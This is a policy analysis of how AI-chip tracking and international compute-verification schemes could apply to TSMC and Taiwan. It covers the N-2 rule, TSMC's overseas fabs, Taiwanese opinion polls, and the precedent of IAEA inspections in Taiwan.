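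Another law, the National Security Act, protects the technology itself. Article 3 forbids anyone acting for a foreign country from stealing trade secrets in "national core key technologies", or from copying or using them without authorization. The Executive Yuan added chipmaking at 14 nm and below to that list in 2023. The article does not stop TSMC from authorizing its Arizona subsidiary to use a process, but it could apply to a foreign inspector in Hsinchu who copied more than TSMC had agreed to show.

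Article 22 may also have a gap. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. Wei said different forms of cooperation were possible but TSMC would have to operate the plant. If Musk's company owned the building and the machines, TSMC might bring advanced technology to the United States without investing much there. Taipei might then have to rely on export permits for technology, or persuade TSMC informally.

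### How to count a generation

The N-2 rule depends on what counts as a generation, and TSMC's newest processes make that unclear. A16 and A14, named for 1.6 and 1.4 nm, follow 2 nm. TSMC planned to start volume production of A16 in the second half of 2026 and of A14 in 2028. It calls A14 a full step beyond 2 nm but treats A16 as part of the 2 nm family. Tom's Hardware pointed out in 2025 that TSMC would soon have two flagship processes at once, and that nobody had said which one the rule would be measured from.

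The two counting methods give different results for the most important plants. The last row assumes that 2 nm production in Arizona starts in 2029.

| Technology abroad | Best in Taiwan at that time | Gap if A16 belongs to 2 nm | Gap if A16 is its own generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm, Arizona, late 2024 | 3 nm | 1 | 1 |
| 3 nm, Arizona, 2027 | A16 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 nm, Kumamoto, 2028 | A14, if it starts first | 2 | 3 |
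| 2 nm, Arizona, 2029 | A14 | 1 | 2 |

By TSMC's classification, the second Arizona fab would break the N-2 rule when it opened, but it would comply if the government counted A16 as a separate generation. Officials can therefore approve TSMC's current schedule and still say they are enforcing the rule.

Under either count, the rule delays the transfer of a technology but does not prevent it. TSMC's first year of 3 nm production in Taiwan was 2023, and it will begin 3 nm production in Arizona about four years later. By the same pattern, 2 nm production would reach Arizona around 2029 or 2030. TSMC may want some delay anyway. Heise notes that the company keeps costs down by perfecting each process near its research centers before moving it abroad.

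### Washington's demand for half

In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Taiwan was considering moving half of its chip production to the United States in return for some kind of security guarantee. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun replied that Taiwan had made no such commitment and that the negotiators had not discussed it in that round. She added, "we will not agree to such a condition" (Ars Technica, *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US*, 2025).

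The 50 percent figure came up again on July 1, 2026, when Trump said the United States "could have 50 percent of the chip market by the time I leave office", which would be January 2029. Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin answered the next day that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and that the United States would never build that many, according to Tseng, Lin and Chao (2026), in *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*. Asked whether Washington might put more pressure on the company, he said Wei was wise enough to handle it.

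Trump's date looks unrealistic. IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026) reports that Lien Hsien-ming, who heads the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, expects less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029. Lien gave this estimate six months before the latest pledge, but fabs announced in July 2026 are very unlikely to be in full production two and a half years later. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28 percent of the world's advanced capacity in 2030, even counting Intel's and Samsung's American plants.

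### Which government could order what

A chip designer can put an identity key in its chips no matter where they are made. The plant's location matters more for production reports, and most for inspections.

| Plant | Who could require production reports | Who could authorize inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Taiwan, through a new law; the United States, through its export rules | Taiwan |
| Arizona | The United States | The United States |
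| Kumamoto | Japan; the United States, through its export rules | Japan |
| Dresden | Germany or the European Union; the United States, through its export rules | Germany |

Congress could require TSMC's Arizona factories to report their wafers, yields and shipments and to let inspectors check them. The US Chip Security Act would not do this, since it exempts chips in the United States, so Congress would have to pass a different law. The US would not need to negotiate with anyone abroad.

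Taipei would keep some influence over the foreign plants because it can attach conditions when it approves an investment. It could require TSMC to send the ministry output records from each new plant abroad. No Taiwanese official appears to have suggested this, and a company could argue that the condition is unrelated to the reasons for the review. If the condition survived such a challenge, Taipei could collect reports from new TSMC plants everywhere, as Washington can through its export rules. Both governments would still need the host government's help to check the reports. Taipei could also try to forbid TSMC from sharing process data with foreign officials, but in Arizona an American court would probably enforce American law.

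TSMC's Dresden plant hardly matters for counting AI chips, although the US foundry rule may apply to its 12 nm products. Kumamoto will matter from 2028, because its second fab, a 3 nm plant, will be able to make AI chips. Kung estimated that this fab would add only one or two percentage points to the share of advanced production abroad, according to TrendForce (2026). But even a small plant could produce enough chips to make a count unreliable if it were left out.

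For now, sending Arizona dies to Taiwan for packaging creates more records than making the whole chip in one place. The dies leave the United States as exports and enter Taiwan as imports, and the finished product needs another declaration when it leaves Taiwan. If the two governments compared these records, a packaging plant that reported good chips as scrap would have to explain why so few chips came out. The comparison would work only if the customs forms identified the dies by model and number and both governments agreed to share the records.

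TSMC also has information about where its chips are going. Wei said in July that the company checks the location, construction and server racks of AI data centers to make sure customers do not leave its chips in storage. By October it was sending its own teams to look at building progress and power supplies in the United States. TSMC makes these checks to plan for demand, and they reveal little about smugglers or small resellers. But they suggest that TSMC could tell a regulator more about its largest customers' data centers than a foundry would normally know.

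### How many AI chips would an Arizona rule reach?

TrendForce reports that Taiwan's economics ministry expects the United States to have 15 percent of production below 5 nm in 2030 and 20 percent in 2036, with Taiwan making the rest. TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nm and better will be in Arizona once it completes the plants it had planned at the time, but it did not say when that would be. All of these forecasts predate the July pledge.

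Let *T* be TSMC's share of the world's AI chips, *a* the share of its advanced capacity in Arizona, and *k* a measure of how much Arizona specializes in AI. If *k* is 2, a wafer made in Arizona is twice as likely to carry AI chips as one made elsewhere. The share of the world's AI chips that a rule in Arizona would reach is then

R = T × ka / (ka + 1 − a)

With *T* at 90 percent, the estimate cited earlier for TSMC's share, the results are as follows.

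| Arizona's share of TSMC's advanced capacity | Reach if Arizona makes the usual mix | Reach if its wafers are twice as likely to carry AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (ministry, 2030) | 14% | 23% |
| 20% (ministry, 2036) | 18% | 30% |
| 30% (TSMC, plants planned before July 2026) | 27% | 42% |
| 46% (upper limit after the July pledge) | 41% | 57% |

The right-hand column is plausible because, as Wei said in January, TSMC's AI customers are in the United States and keep asking for more from the Arizona fab. But phone makers will use those plants too, and nobody outside TSMC knows the split between the two.

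The last row uses assumptions that deliberately favor Arizona. It assumes that the 30 percent would have come from four fabs, that all four new plants make wafers in similar quantities, and that Taiwan builds nothing beyond what TSMC had already planned. Arizona would then have 60 units of capacity against Taiwan's 70, or 46 percent of the combined total. But some of the new plants will do packaging, and TSMC keeps adding fabs in Taiwan.

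These are shares of dies, and a rule that counted finished chips in Arizona would cover fewer of them until packaging plants open there. The newest products would stay outside the rule for longer than the averages suggest. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, for example, use a 3 nm process, so TSMC cannot make them in Arizona before the second fab starts in 2027. A front company could also avoid an American production report by ordering its dies from Tainan, so the rule would mostly count chips for well-known American companies that have little reason to hide them.

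### Does Taipei's consent matter less?

For some purposes, TSMC's Arizona factories could let Washington set rules without a vote in Taiwan's legislature. Washington might want chips with a complete history for its own agencies, or for export to countries where it fears smuggling. Once Arizona has packaging, inspectors there could follow each chip from the wafer to the finished product and enter it in a chip registry. Washington could then require certain buyers to use only those chips. Each new American plant would make that easier.

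The foreign plants make much less difference to a count of all AI chips. Inspectors who see only 30 percent of production can't say how many chips the rest contains. Nor could they treat an unregistered GPU as suspicious, because most legitimate ones would also be unregistered. Even if Trump got his 50 percent, a full count would need access to the other half, which Taipei could still refuse.

The N-2 rule does less to keep AI chip production in Taiwan than it appears to. AI chips usually do not use the newest process, and AI accelerators are currently made on the 3 nm and 5 nm processes, which the rule already allows abroad or soon will. Those two processes brought in 61 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while 2 nm brought in 8 percent. AI chips could move to newer processes, since TSMC designed A16 partly for AI and similar uses. For now, most AI chips come from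 Taiwan because most of the suitable fabs are there, and the N-2 rule would not stop TSMC from building more of them elsewhere.

Taipei's position therefore depends on how fast TSMC builds at home, and that depends on land, electricity and customers. Wei told investors in January that his first worry was whether Taiwan would have enough electricity. The ministry forecasts that Taiwan will still have about four fifths of advanced production in 2036, and it would keep more than half even if Arizona reached its upper limit. Taipei could use the years until then to set terms for a scheme, such as keeping the records in Taiwan. It would have less to offer later, because Washington could verify many chips without it.

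The new plants also make a complete scheme harder to negotiate. Counting all of TSMC's AI chips currently requires cooperation from Taiwan and the United States, and from 2028 it will also require cooperation from Japan.

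## What do Taiwanese voters think?

No published Taiwanese poll appears to have asked about chip tracking, foreign inspectors in fabs or disclosure of TSMC's production records. Pollsters have asked about TSMC's investment in the United States and about trust in Washington, and the answers to both depend heavily on which party the respondent supports. Voters' views on tracking therefore have to be inferred from polls on other subjects, whose results can change a lot with small changes in wording.

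### TSMC's investment in the United States

The most detailed poll on TSMC's extra $100 billion investment in Arizona is in the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation's *國際情勢巨變下的台灣政局* (2025). The foundation (TPOF) interviewed 1,079 adults by landline and mobile phone on March 10–12, 2025, a week after TSMC announced the investment. Its chairman, You Ying-lung, lost the 2019 race for DPP leader to Cho Jung-tai, now the premier, and has often criticized the party since.

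TPOF asked whether people were glad about TSMC's decision to invest in the United States. About 43 percent were glad and 44 percent were not, a difference well within the margin of error. Opinion split by party. DPP supporters welcomed the investment by 63 percent to 25, while KMT supporters opposed it by 73 to 23 and TPP supporters by 61 to 34. People who supported no party leaned against it, 42 to 33. The national result was close to even only because DPP supporters made up 37 percent of the sample, since about 31 percent of everyone else were glad.

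Education mattered less. Among university graduates, 50 percent were glad and 40 percent were not, compared with 36 percent and 52 percent among people who had finished only high school.

TPOF also found that 62 percent thought the investment would help relations with the United States, so at least 19 percent of the sample must have expected it to help without being glad about it. These people might also accept a tracking scheme for the sake of American support, though nobody has asked them.

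A poll from the previous month looks much more one-sided. The Foundation for the People, a Taiwanese think tank, found that 84.8 percent of respondents opposed transferring TSMC's 2 nm process to the United States, including 60.8 percent who strongly opposed it (Lu, 2025, *Majority in Taiwan opposes TSMC tech transfer to U.S.*). The foundation seems close to the KMT, since the party's Johnny Chiang, the legislature's deputy speaker, commented on the results. It recruited 1,042 people through Facebook advertisements on February 18–21 and weighted their responses to match the population. People who click on a political survey may have stronger opinions than people who answer a random phone call, and weighting by age or region does not correct for that.

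Even so, party affiliation alone can't explain such a lopsided result. If the sample had the same mix of parties as TPOF's, and everyone except DPP supporters had opposed the transfer, total opposition would have been 63 percent. To reach 85 percent, about six in ten DPP supporters would have had to oppose it too.

The two polls asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. TPOF asked about a company's decision to spend money abroad, and the Foundation for the People asked about moving its best technology. Many DPP supporters could welcome the spending and oppose the transfer, which is roughly their government's position. The polls suggest that voters of all parties would object to inspectors who could learn how TSMC makes its chips, but they provide little evidence of how voters would view inspectors who only counted chips.

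Voters also split along party lines over whether the investment makes Taiwan safer. Wen-Chin Wu, a political scientist at Academia Sinica, runs a series of surveys called "American Portrait". Wu found sharp polarization over chip production abroad, according to *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, published by APARC, a research center at Stanford University. Some respondents thought that producing chips abroad strengthened deterrence and ties with Washington, while others feared that it would weaken the silicon shield. APARC gives no percentages. The question was about moving factories, so it does not measure how many people believe that chips protect Taiwan.

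### Trust in Washington

Anyone proposing to send TSMC's records to the US government would be asking Taiwanese voters to trust that government. In a survey of 1,195 voters on April 16–22, 2026, only 24 percent considered the United States a trustworthy ally, according to Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?* (2026). That view was held by about 45 percent of DPP supporters, 12 percent of TPP supporters and 8 percent of KMT supporters. Brookings is an American think tank with no tie to a Taiwanese party.

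DPP supporters' trust in the United States has fallen by about five points a year since July 2024, and fewer than half of them now trust it. They are the voters most likely to back an American proposal.

Pollsters get different answers when they ask whether the United States would help in a war:

- TPOF asked in March 2025 whether people believed that the United States would send troops if China attacked. About 39 percent did and 52 percent did not.
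- Brookings asked in April 2026 how likely the United States was to come to Taiwan's aid. About 35 percent thought it likely, 40 percent thought it unlikely and 26 percent were neutral.
- In Wu's surveys, more than half were confident that the United States would use force to defend Taiwan.

The first two results are closer than they look, because Brookings counted a neutral group and TPOF did not. Among people who took a side, 43 percent expected help in TPOF's poll and 47 percent in Brookings'. Wu's higher figure is harder to reconcile. It may come from an earlier wave, since APARC also reports that confidence fell by about ten points after Trump's election. TPOF instead recorded a 9.4-point rise between November 2024 and March 2025, but its November poll may already have reflected the fall.

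Some Taiwanese voters expect American help without trusting the United States. In the Brookings survey, 67 percent of DPP supporters thought the United States would come to Taiwan's aid, over 20 points more than the share who considered it a trustworthy ally. A voter can expect the US government to defend Taiwan out of self-interest and still not want it to hold TSMC's production records.

### Where opinion crosses party lines

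Voters agree much more about the threat from China than about what to do in response. In a September 2026 poll by the Taiwan Inspiration Association (TIA), a private group, over 80 percent called the activity of Chinese coast guard and research ships around Taiwan a serious threat, including large majorities in every party (李, 2026, *TIA民調》跨黨派破8成認中共威脅！近7成力挺國防預算破GDP3%*). The same poll showed a wide split over defense spending.

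| Respondents who... | All | DPP | KMT | TPP | No party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were glad about TSMC's US investment (TPOF, March 2025) | 43% | 63% | 23% | 34% | 33% |
| Thought it would help US ties (TPOF, March 2025) | 62% | 83% | 39% | 48% | 55% |
| Considered the US a trustworthy ally (Brookings, April 2026) | 24% | 45% | 8% | 12% | – |
| Supported Lai's special defense budget (Brookings, April 2026) | 54% | 87% | 27% | – | 48% |
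| Supported defense spending above 3% of GDP (TIA, September 2026) | 69% | 94% | 48% | 39% | 58% |
| Called China's ships a serious threat (TIA, September 2026) | 82% | 95% | 69% | 71% | 77% |

The gap between DPP and KMT supporters is 26 points on the Chinese threat and at least 37 points on every other question in the table. On defense spending, Brookings asked about a $40 billion special budget that Lai had proposed, while TIA asked about the cabinet's annual budget. KMT supporters were 21 points more favorable to the annual budget. Some of them may have opposed the special budget because Lai's name was attached to it, but the polls were also conducted five months apart by different pollsters.

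Figures for a single party are less precise than the totals. At 95 percent confidence, the margin of error in percentage points is roughly 98/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people asked. That gives 3 points for TPOF's whole sample, but about 7 for its 222 KMT supporters and 8 for its 146 TPP supporters. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the large differences between parties, but it could often explain the difference between the KMT and the TPP.

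TPP supporters matter disproportionately because the DPP could pass a tracking law with their party's eight votes. They seem to be moving away from the DPP's worldview. Between 2025 and 2026, the share with a positive view of China rose by 11.9 points and the share with a positive view of the United States fell by 8.4, according to Brookings. Each survey included only about 160 TPP supporters, if their share was the same as in TPOF's polling. With samples that small, the fall in positive views of the United States could be due to chance, but the rise in positive views of China probably is not.

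Voters without a party are less settled, and they can influence the opposition. They favored Lai's special defense budget by 48 to 41 percent. In May 2026 the opposition-controlled legislature passed a smaller version, worth $25 billion. Brookings suggests that the KMT did so partly to avoid alienating independents who wanted more defense spending but didn't necessarily support Lai. The opposition might likewise pass a reduced version of a chip-tracking bill that it could claim as its own. That would require independents to care about chip tracking, and there is no evidence yet that they know about it.

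### How much the wording matters

Polls on "one country, two systems", Beijing's formula for ruling Taiwan, are the clearest recent example of question wording affecting results. In April 2026, 22.4 percent of respondents accepted the formula in a poll by the online newspaper My-Formosa. In September the same survey director got 12.1 percent, and in October the Mainland Affairs Council, the cabinet agency for relations with China, got 7.2 percent (張 2026, *陸委會10月最新民調「百萬人接受一國兩制」 黃暐瀚：台灣人必須共同面對*). The commentator Huang Wei-han attributes the fall between April and September to changes in phrases about peaceful unification and the absence of war. The council went further, asking whether respondents would accept Communist rule and the loss of freedom and democracy. Opinion may also have shifted over those six months, but probably not enough to explain the whole two-thirds drop.

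The council works for a DPP government, and in its polls it often asks people to endorse that government's positions. For the October poll, the research company Ipsos interviewed 1,073 adults by phone. About 79 percent agreed that Taiwan and the People's Republic of China are not subordinate to each other, and 80.2 percent supported changing the law to stop Beijing from using people from abroad to commit crimes in Taiwan, according to 謝 (2026), in *陸委會民調：近8成民眾贊成政府主張兩岸互不隸屬*.

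The United Daily News, a newspaper that leans toward the KMT, asked instead about Lai's performance. In September 2025, 63 percent disapproved of his China policy and 26 percent were satisfied, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan public increasingly critical of cross-strait policy* (2025). Both polls can be right, because a voter can agree that Beijing has no claim to Taiwan and still think that Lai handles Beijing badly. Similarly, even if a large majority wanted to keep AI chips away from China, they might not support Lai's way of doing it.

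### The questions nobody has asked

Press accounts of the council's poll results from August, October and November 2026 mention no question about chip exports to China. None of the 30 questions in Duke University's *2025 Taiwan National Security Studies Survey* (2025) concerns chips either. The closest is whether Taiwan should strengthen or reduce economic ties with mainland China, and another is whether Beijing would use Taiwan's economic dependence to demand political concessions. The answers would be a poor guide to views on export controls, because someone who wants to sell China more fruit and machine tools may still want to ban the sale of AI servers to China.

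There also seem to be no published polls on the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. The closest evidence dates from long before it was signed. In a TPOF poll of 1,080 adults in April 2025, days after Trump announced new tariffs, 82 percent called the tariffs unreasonable and 86 percent expected them to have a large effect on Taiwan's economy (TPOF, *美中兩大強權衝擊下的台灣民意*, 2025). In a February 2025 poll by the Foundation for the People, 62.4 percent thought the United States had the upper hand in trade negotiations. These answers show resentment of American pressure, which could extend to any tracking commitment that came out of trade talks, but they don't show whether voters accept the final deal.

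Existing polls support guesses in both directions about how voters would see chip tracking. If they saw a chip registry as a way to catch smugglers who supply China, support might be close to the 80 percent who wanted new laws against crimes directed by Beijing. If they saw it as giving TSMC's secrets to foreigners, opposition might be close to the 85 percent who did not want the 2 nm process to leave Taiwan. If they saw it mainly as a favor to Washington, they might divide by party, as they did over Arizona. The 80 and 85 percent figures come from questions that were easy to agree with, so the real majorities would probably be smaller.

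TSMC's opinion would matter too. In a poll released in April 2025, nearly 70 percent of respondents wanted Morris Chang, the company's founder, to represent Taiwan in the tariff talks, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan public backs Morris Chang for tariff negotiations* (2025). Chang is a national figure who has retired from the company, so the result may not extend to its current managers. But his opposition would make it harder for a minister to open TSMC's fabs to inspectors.

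A pollster could settle much of this cheaply. TPOF could ask half of its usual sample about recording every AI chip to stop smuggling to China, and ask the other half the same question with the words "at the request of the United States" added. With about 540 people in each half, a gap of more than 6 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. A separate question could ask whether a Taiwanese ministry or a foreign government should keep the records.

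### How the government answered its critics

Public criticism has so far brought reassurances from the government and TSMC, as it did over the company's March 2025 investment. On March 6, three days after the announcement, when the KMT was already attacking the investment, Lai and TSMC's C.C. Wei held a joint press conference. *TSMC chip plans in US fuel China security fears in Taiwan* (Li, 2025) reports that both men denied that Trump's pressure had caused the investment, and that Wei promised to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan. Antonia Hmaidi of MERICS, a German research institute on China, told Li that she thought TSMC would not have increased its investment without that pressure.

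The government adjusted its message but did not change the decision. Wei's promise matched a February poll by the Foundation for the People, in which most respondents objected to moving the 2 nm process. But keeping the best technology at home was already government policy, and there is no evidence that Lai was responding to a poll. He also had little reason to go further, since his approval rating in TPOF's March survey was 48.9 percent, half a point higher than in February.

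Lai repeated this reassurance in June 2026. According to Newtalk's *台積電的心和根都在台灣* (2026), he asked Wei to skip a business trip to the United States to attend a groundbreaking ceremony in Pingtung, in southern Taiwan, where Lai said that TSMC's heart and roots were in Taiwan. If his government agreed to let outsiders count chips in Hsinchu, it would probably defend the decision similarly, with Wei standing beside the president and promising that nobody would see how TSMC makes its chips.

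## Could an international scheme operate in Taiwan, which most states do not recognize?

An international scheme could probably operate in Taiwan even though most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, because nuclear inspections already do. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, kept working there after Taiwan lost its UN seat in 1971. Chip factories would be harder to inspect than nuclear sites because they contain valuable trade secrets. An agreement to limit AI would also have to satisfy China, which would want some control over the inspectors.

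### What the proposals ask of chip factories

American export controls are meant to keep chips out of China, so Washington alone decides what evidence is good enough. If an agreement limited AI development in both countries, Beijing would need evidence too, and it would have little reason to trust an American count of the chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip production and track each new chip until it is installed. Plants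 that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's governing council could cap total production.

The drafters leave the methods for monitoring a plant to a future annex. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists candidates, including human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. Inspectors would check that a fab had the capacity it claimed, built the agreed features into its chips, and was not making or shipping any in secret.

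*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that fabs report their output, specifications and sales to an international registry. Inspectors would carry out regular and surprise audits, comparing the reports with the fab's own logs, customs documents and purchases by large cloud companies. Either an international body or national regulators could appoint the inspectors. If national regulators did, Taiwan's economics ministry could send its own staff to inspect TSMC.

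Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only three include fab inspections. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include data center inspections, and six track chip production.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also concentrates on data centers. In one of its schemes, countries install special verification hardware in data centers and build a data center, checked by all sides, for running confidential tests. The report, from a group led by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, rates rules on data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

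Checks in data centers only cover chips that inspectors know about. MIRI's researchers estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned amount of training. If the work divides perfectly among *n* chips, the time in days is

t = 730 × 16 / n

With 20,000 hidden chips, it would take about 14 hours. Real training would be slower, but 20,000 chips are just about 0.1% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Missing one chip in a thousand would be a great success for an export control, but it could cause a treaty like MIRI's to fail. That is the main reason for an international scheme to count chips in Taiwan rather than rely on what data centers declare.

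### Why Taiwan cannot simply join

On October 25, 1971, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758 (XXVI)* recognized the government in Beijing as the only legitimate representative of China. It also expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then Taiwan's president, from the UN and "all the organizations related to it". In January 2024 only 11 UN members and the Holy See had formal relations with Taiwan.

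UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 settles who represents China, and its operative sentence does not mention Taiwan. Taipei has accused Beijing of "intentionally misinterpreting" it to keep Taiwan out, according to CNN (2021), but UN bodies have usually deferred to Beijing. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the United States and Japan supported observer status for Taiwan at the World Health Organization. Prospect reports that in 2005 the organization's staff instead signed a secret memorandum with Beijing, which required China's health ministry to approve any contact with Taiwan in advance except in an acute emergency. A chip agency with a similar rule could not make a surprise inspection in Hsinchu unless Beijing agreed first.

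The wording of a treaty could cause trouble before the first inspection. MIRI's draft makes each party responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction. Beijing could claim that its jurisdiction includes TSMC's plants and offer to declare them itself, which no government in Taipei could accept. If the treaty listed Taiwan as a separate party, Beijing would probably refuse to sign.

Leaving Taiwan out would be worse, because MIRI's draft treaty includes a presumption against selling AI chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside the member states. Read literally, this would stop ASML from supplying TSMC, the chipmaker that most members depend on. MIRI suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it and accept inspections through a separate arrangement, modeled on its nuclear agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

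### How nuclear inspections survived 1971

The United States agreed in 1955 to help Taiwan with civilian nuclear power, provided it could check that Taiwan used the equipment peacefully. A 1964 agreement between the United States, Taiwan and the IAEA transferred those checks to the agency. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a replacement agreement in February 1971, and the three parties signed it on December 6, six weeks after the UN voted to recognize Beijing and three days before the board did the same.

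The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1972) shows how it works:

- The IAEA keeps a list of the equipment, buildings and materials it checks in Taiwan. The list includes nuclear material that Taiwan produces with American equipment.
- The United States suspends its own right to check anything on the list.
- If the IAEA can no longer check an item, the item comes off the list automatically, which ends the suspension of American rights. The IAEA may also give Washington what it knows about the item.
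- Any of the three can leave with six months' notice, though some material stays under inspection.

Driving the IAEA out of Taiwan would therefore have brought American inspectors back. That probably made it less attractive for Beijing to try.

Secret telegrams from Romanian diplomats describe how the IAEA handled the change. Romania was on the agency's board and supported Beijing. In March 1972 the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported that the agency's lawyers considered the Taiwan agreements valid unless the board decided otherwise. The agency had also delayed publishing the new agreement until after a board meeting, to avoid a debate. A month later Aninoiu (1972) reported in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* that the agency was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling Beijing all the details. It had chosen an American inspector,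 Lewis Solem.

Other governments wanted the inspections to continue for their own reasons. Canada was supplying Taiwan with a research reactor, and the Japanese head of the agency's legal department said that stopping would endanger Japan. By September the agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, felt obliged to inspect the reactor as long as the agreements were in force, according to Popescu (1972). The Romanian Embassy in Vienna reported in November that Canada had sought Beijing's tacit approval. In another telegram that month, Aninoiu wrote that the agency believed ending the inspections would not persuade China to join.

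These accounts are secondhand, but the people who wrote them opposed the inspections and had little reason to exaggerate the support for them. The arrangement continued after the United States broke off formal relations with Taipei in 1979 and after China joined the IAEA in 1984. The agency now treats its dealings with Taiwan as non-governmental. China's membership did not prevent the agency from expanding its work in Taiwan. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection measures through an exchange of letters, according to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission.

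### What ended the weapons program

IAEA inspections did not stop Taiwan from working toward a nuclear weapon. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, counts Taiwan among four places that moved secret weapons programs forward in the 1980s and 1990s despite the inspections. Declassified documents in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) show that Taiwan also resisted direct American pressure and tried hard to keep its suspect research going, even though it was an ally that depended on the United States.

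Washington added its own controls, making Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and return US-supplied plutonium. A secret agreement in 1977 restricted Taiwan's nuclear work, but it failed for technical reasons, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. In the 1980s Taiwan tried again to build a secret plant for separating plutonium. It had not decided to make a weapon but wanted to be able to make one within a few months, according to The Diplomat (2019).

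Chang Hsien-yi, a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been passing information to the United States, exposed the plan. The United States smuggled him out in January 1988. By March Taiwan had stopped building the plant under American pressure and shut down a reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). This was the research reactor from Canada that the IAEA had been anxious to inspect in 1972.

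A chip scheme would also need informants, since a hidden production line is hard to find from the records of the company hiding it. But Washington could not handle a violation as quietly as it did in 1988. The Diplomat notes that the United States did not challenge Taiwan's nuclear program in multilateral forums. If American officials found undeclared AI chips in Taiwan and settled the matter privately, Beijing would suspect that the chips had gone to the United States.

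### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear agreement solves the problem of recognition by having the IAEA inspect a list of facilities and materials, so the agency does not have to decide which state they belong to. A chip agreement could likewise list TSMC's plants by address. The United States also has similar leverage in both cases, since the nuclear agreement covers material that Taiwan makes with American equipment, much as the Foreign Direct Product Rule covers chips made with American machines.

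Commercial secrets are a bigger problem for chip inspections than they were for nuclear inspections. Foreign companies designed Taiwan's reactors, and IAEA inspectors mainly wanted to know where the fuel was, so a leak might have embarrassed Taiwan but would not have helped a competitor take over its most important industry. An inspector who walks through a TSMC fab could learn things that would be very valuable to Chinese chipmakers.

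Inspectors could stay outside the plants. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile plants for up to 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them, but they could not enter the plants. MIRI's drafters warn that it is much harder to tell what a chip does from its appearance, but they also note that AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Gate checks would therefore probably work better at a packaging plant, where the memory is added, than at a fab, but they would not show how many working dies the fab had made.

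China would also have much more control under MIRI's draft treaty than it has at the IAEA, where it is one of 35 board members. The treaty's council would start with only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree before the council could appoint the technical body's head or approve a challenge inspection, which a government requests when it suspects cheating. Either could veto the technical body's decisions. Taiwan would need Beijing's consent even to attend the council's discussions.

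Taipei could ask for the right to reject individual inspectors, as countries can at the IAEA, and use it to keep Chinese nationals out of its plants. Chinese officials could still read the inspectors' reports, unless the technical body gave the council only the number of chips of each model and any discrepancies, and the detailed records stayed in Taiwan. Beijing might consider that too little information, especially if it suspected that TSMC was hiding chips for American customers.

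In the nuclear case, Taiwan was the suspect, and it got reactors and fuel in return for accepting inspections. Under an AI treaty, the main suspects would be the United States and China, and Taiwan would have to open its factories so that the two countries could trust each other. That gives Taiwan a stronger claim to something in return, such as a guarantee that TSMC could keep buying foreign machines.

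### Three ways to include Taiwan

Taiwan could follow the treaty unilaterally by announcing that it would comply, requiring chipmakers to report their output and publishing the totals. No other government would have to recognize Taiwan or sign anything with it. Taiwan already does something similar with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it says it is bound by. It signed that treaty before losing its UN seat, although MIRI's drafters treat it as a non-member. It also follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's export guidelines without being a member.

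If Taiwan announced that it would report unilaterally, Beijing would have to believe numbers from a government it refuses to deal with. Taiwan could hire a neutral auditing firm to check them, which would help, but a future government could cancel the contract or withdraw the announcement. Unilateral reporting would be useful preparation for a treaty, but probably not enough to support one.

The American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, which signed the 2026 trade agreement, could also sign a chip agreement. Members of the international treaty would then accept the inspection results as if Taiwan had joined. American inspectors alone would not satisfy China, because American companies are TSMC's biggest customers, so the treaty's technical body would have to do the inspections, with the United States as a third party.

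The agreement could borrow the IAEA's rule that American rights return if the agency can't do its job, but for chips this rule would protect Washington and not Beijing. China might demand a different one, such as a halt to AI chip production until inspections resumed. That would be very expensive for Taiwan, and Beijing could abuse the rule by blocking inspections in order to shut down TSMC.

One option is to check the chips only after they leave Taiwan. Countries that import AI chips from Taiwan could register them on arrival and let inspectors visit the data centers that use them. Taiwan would only have to provide accurate export declarations. But nobody would verify how many chips the factories had made, and the United States would be reporting on its own imports, which is where China would suspect cheating.

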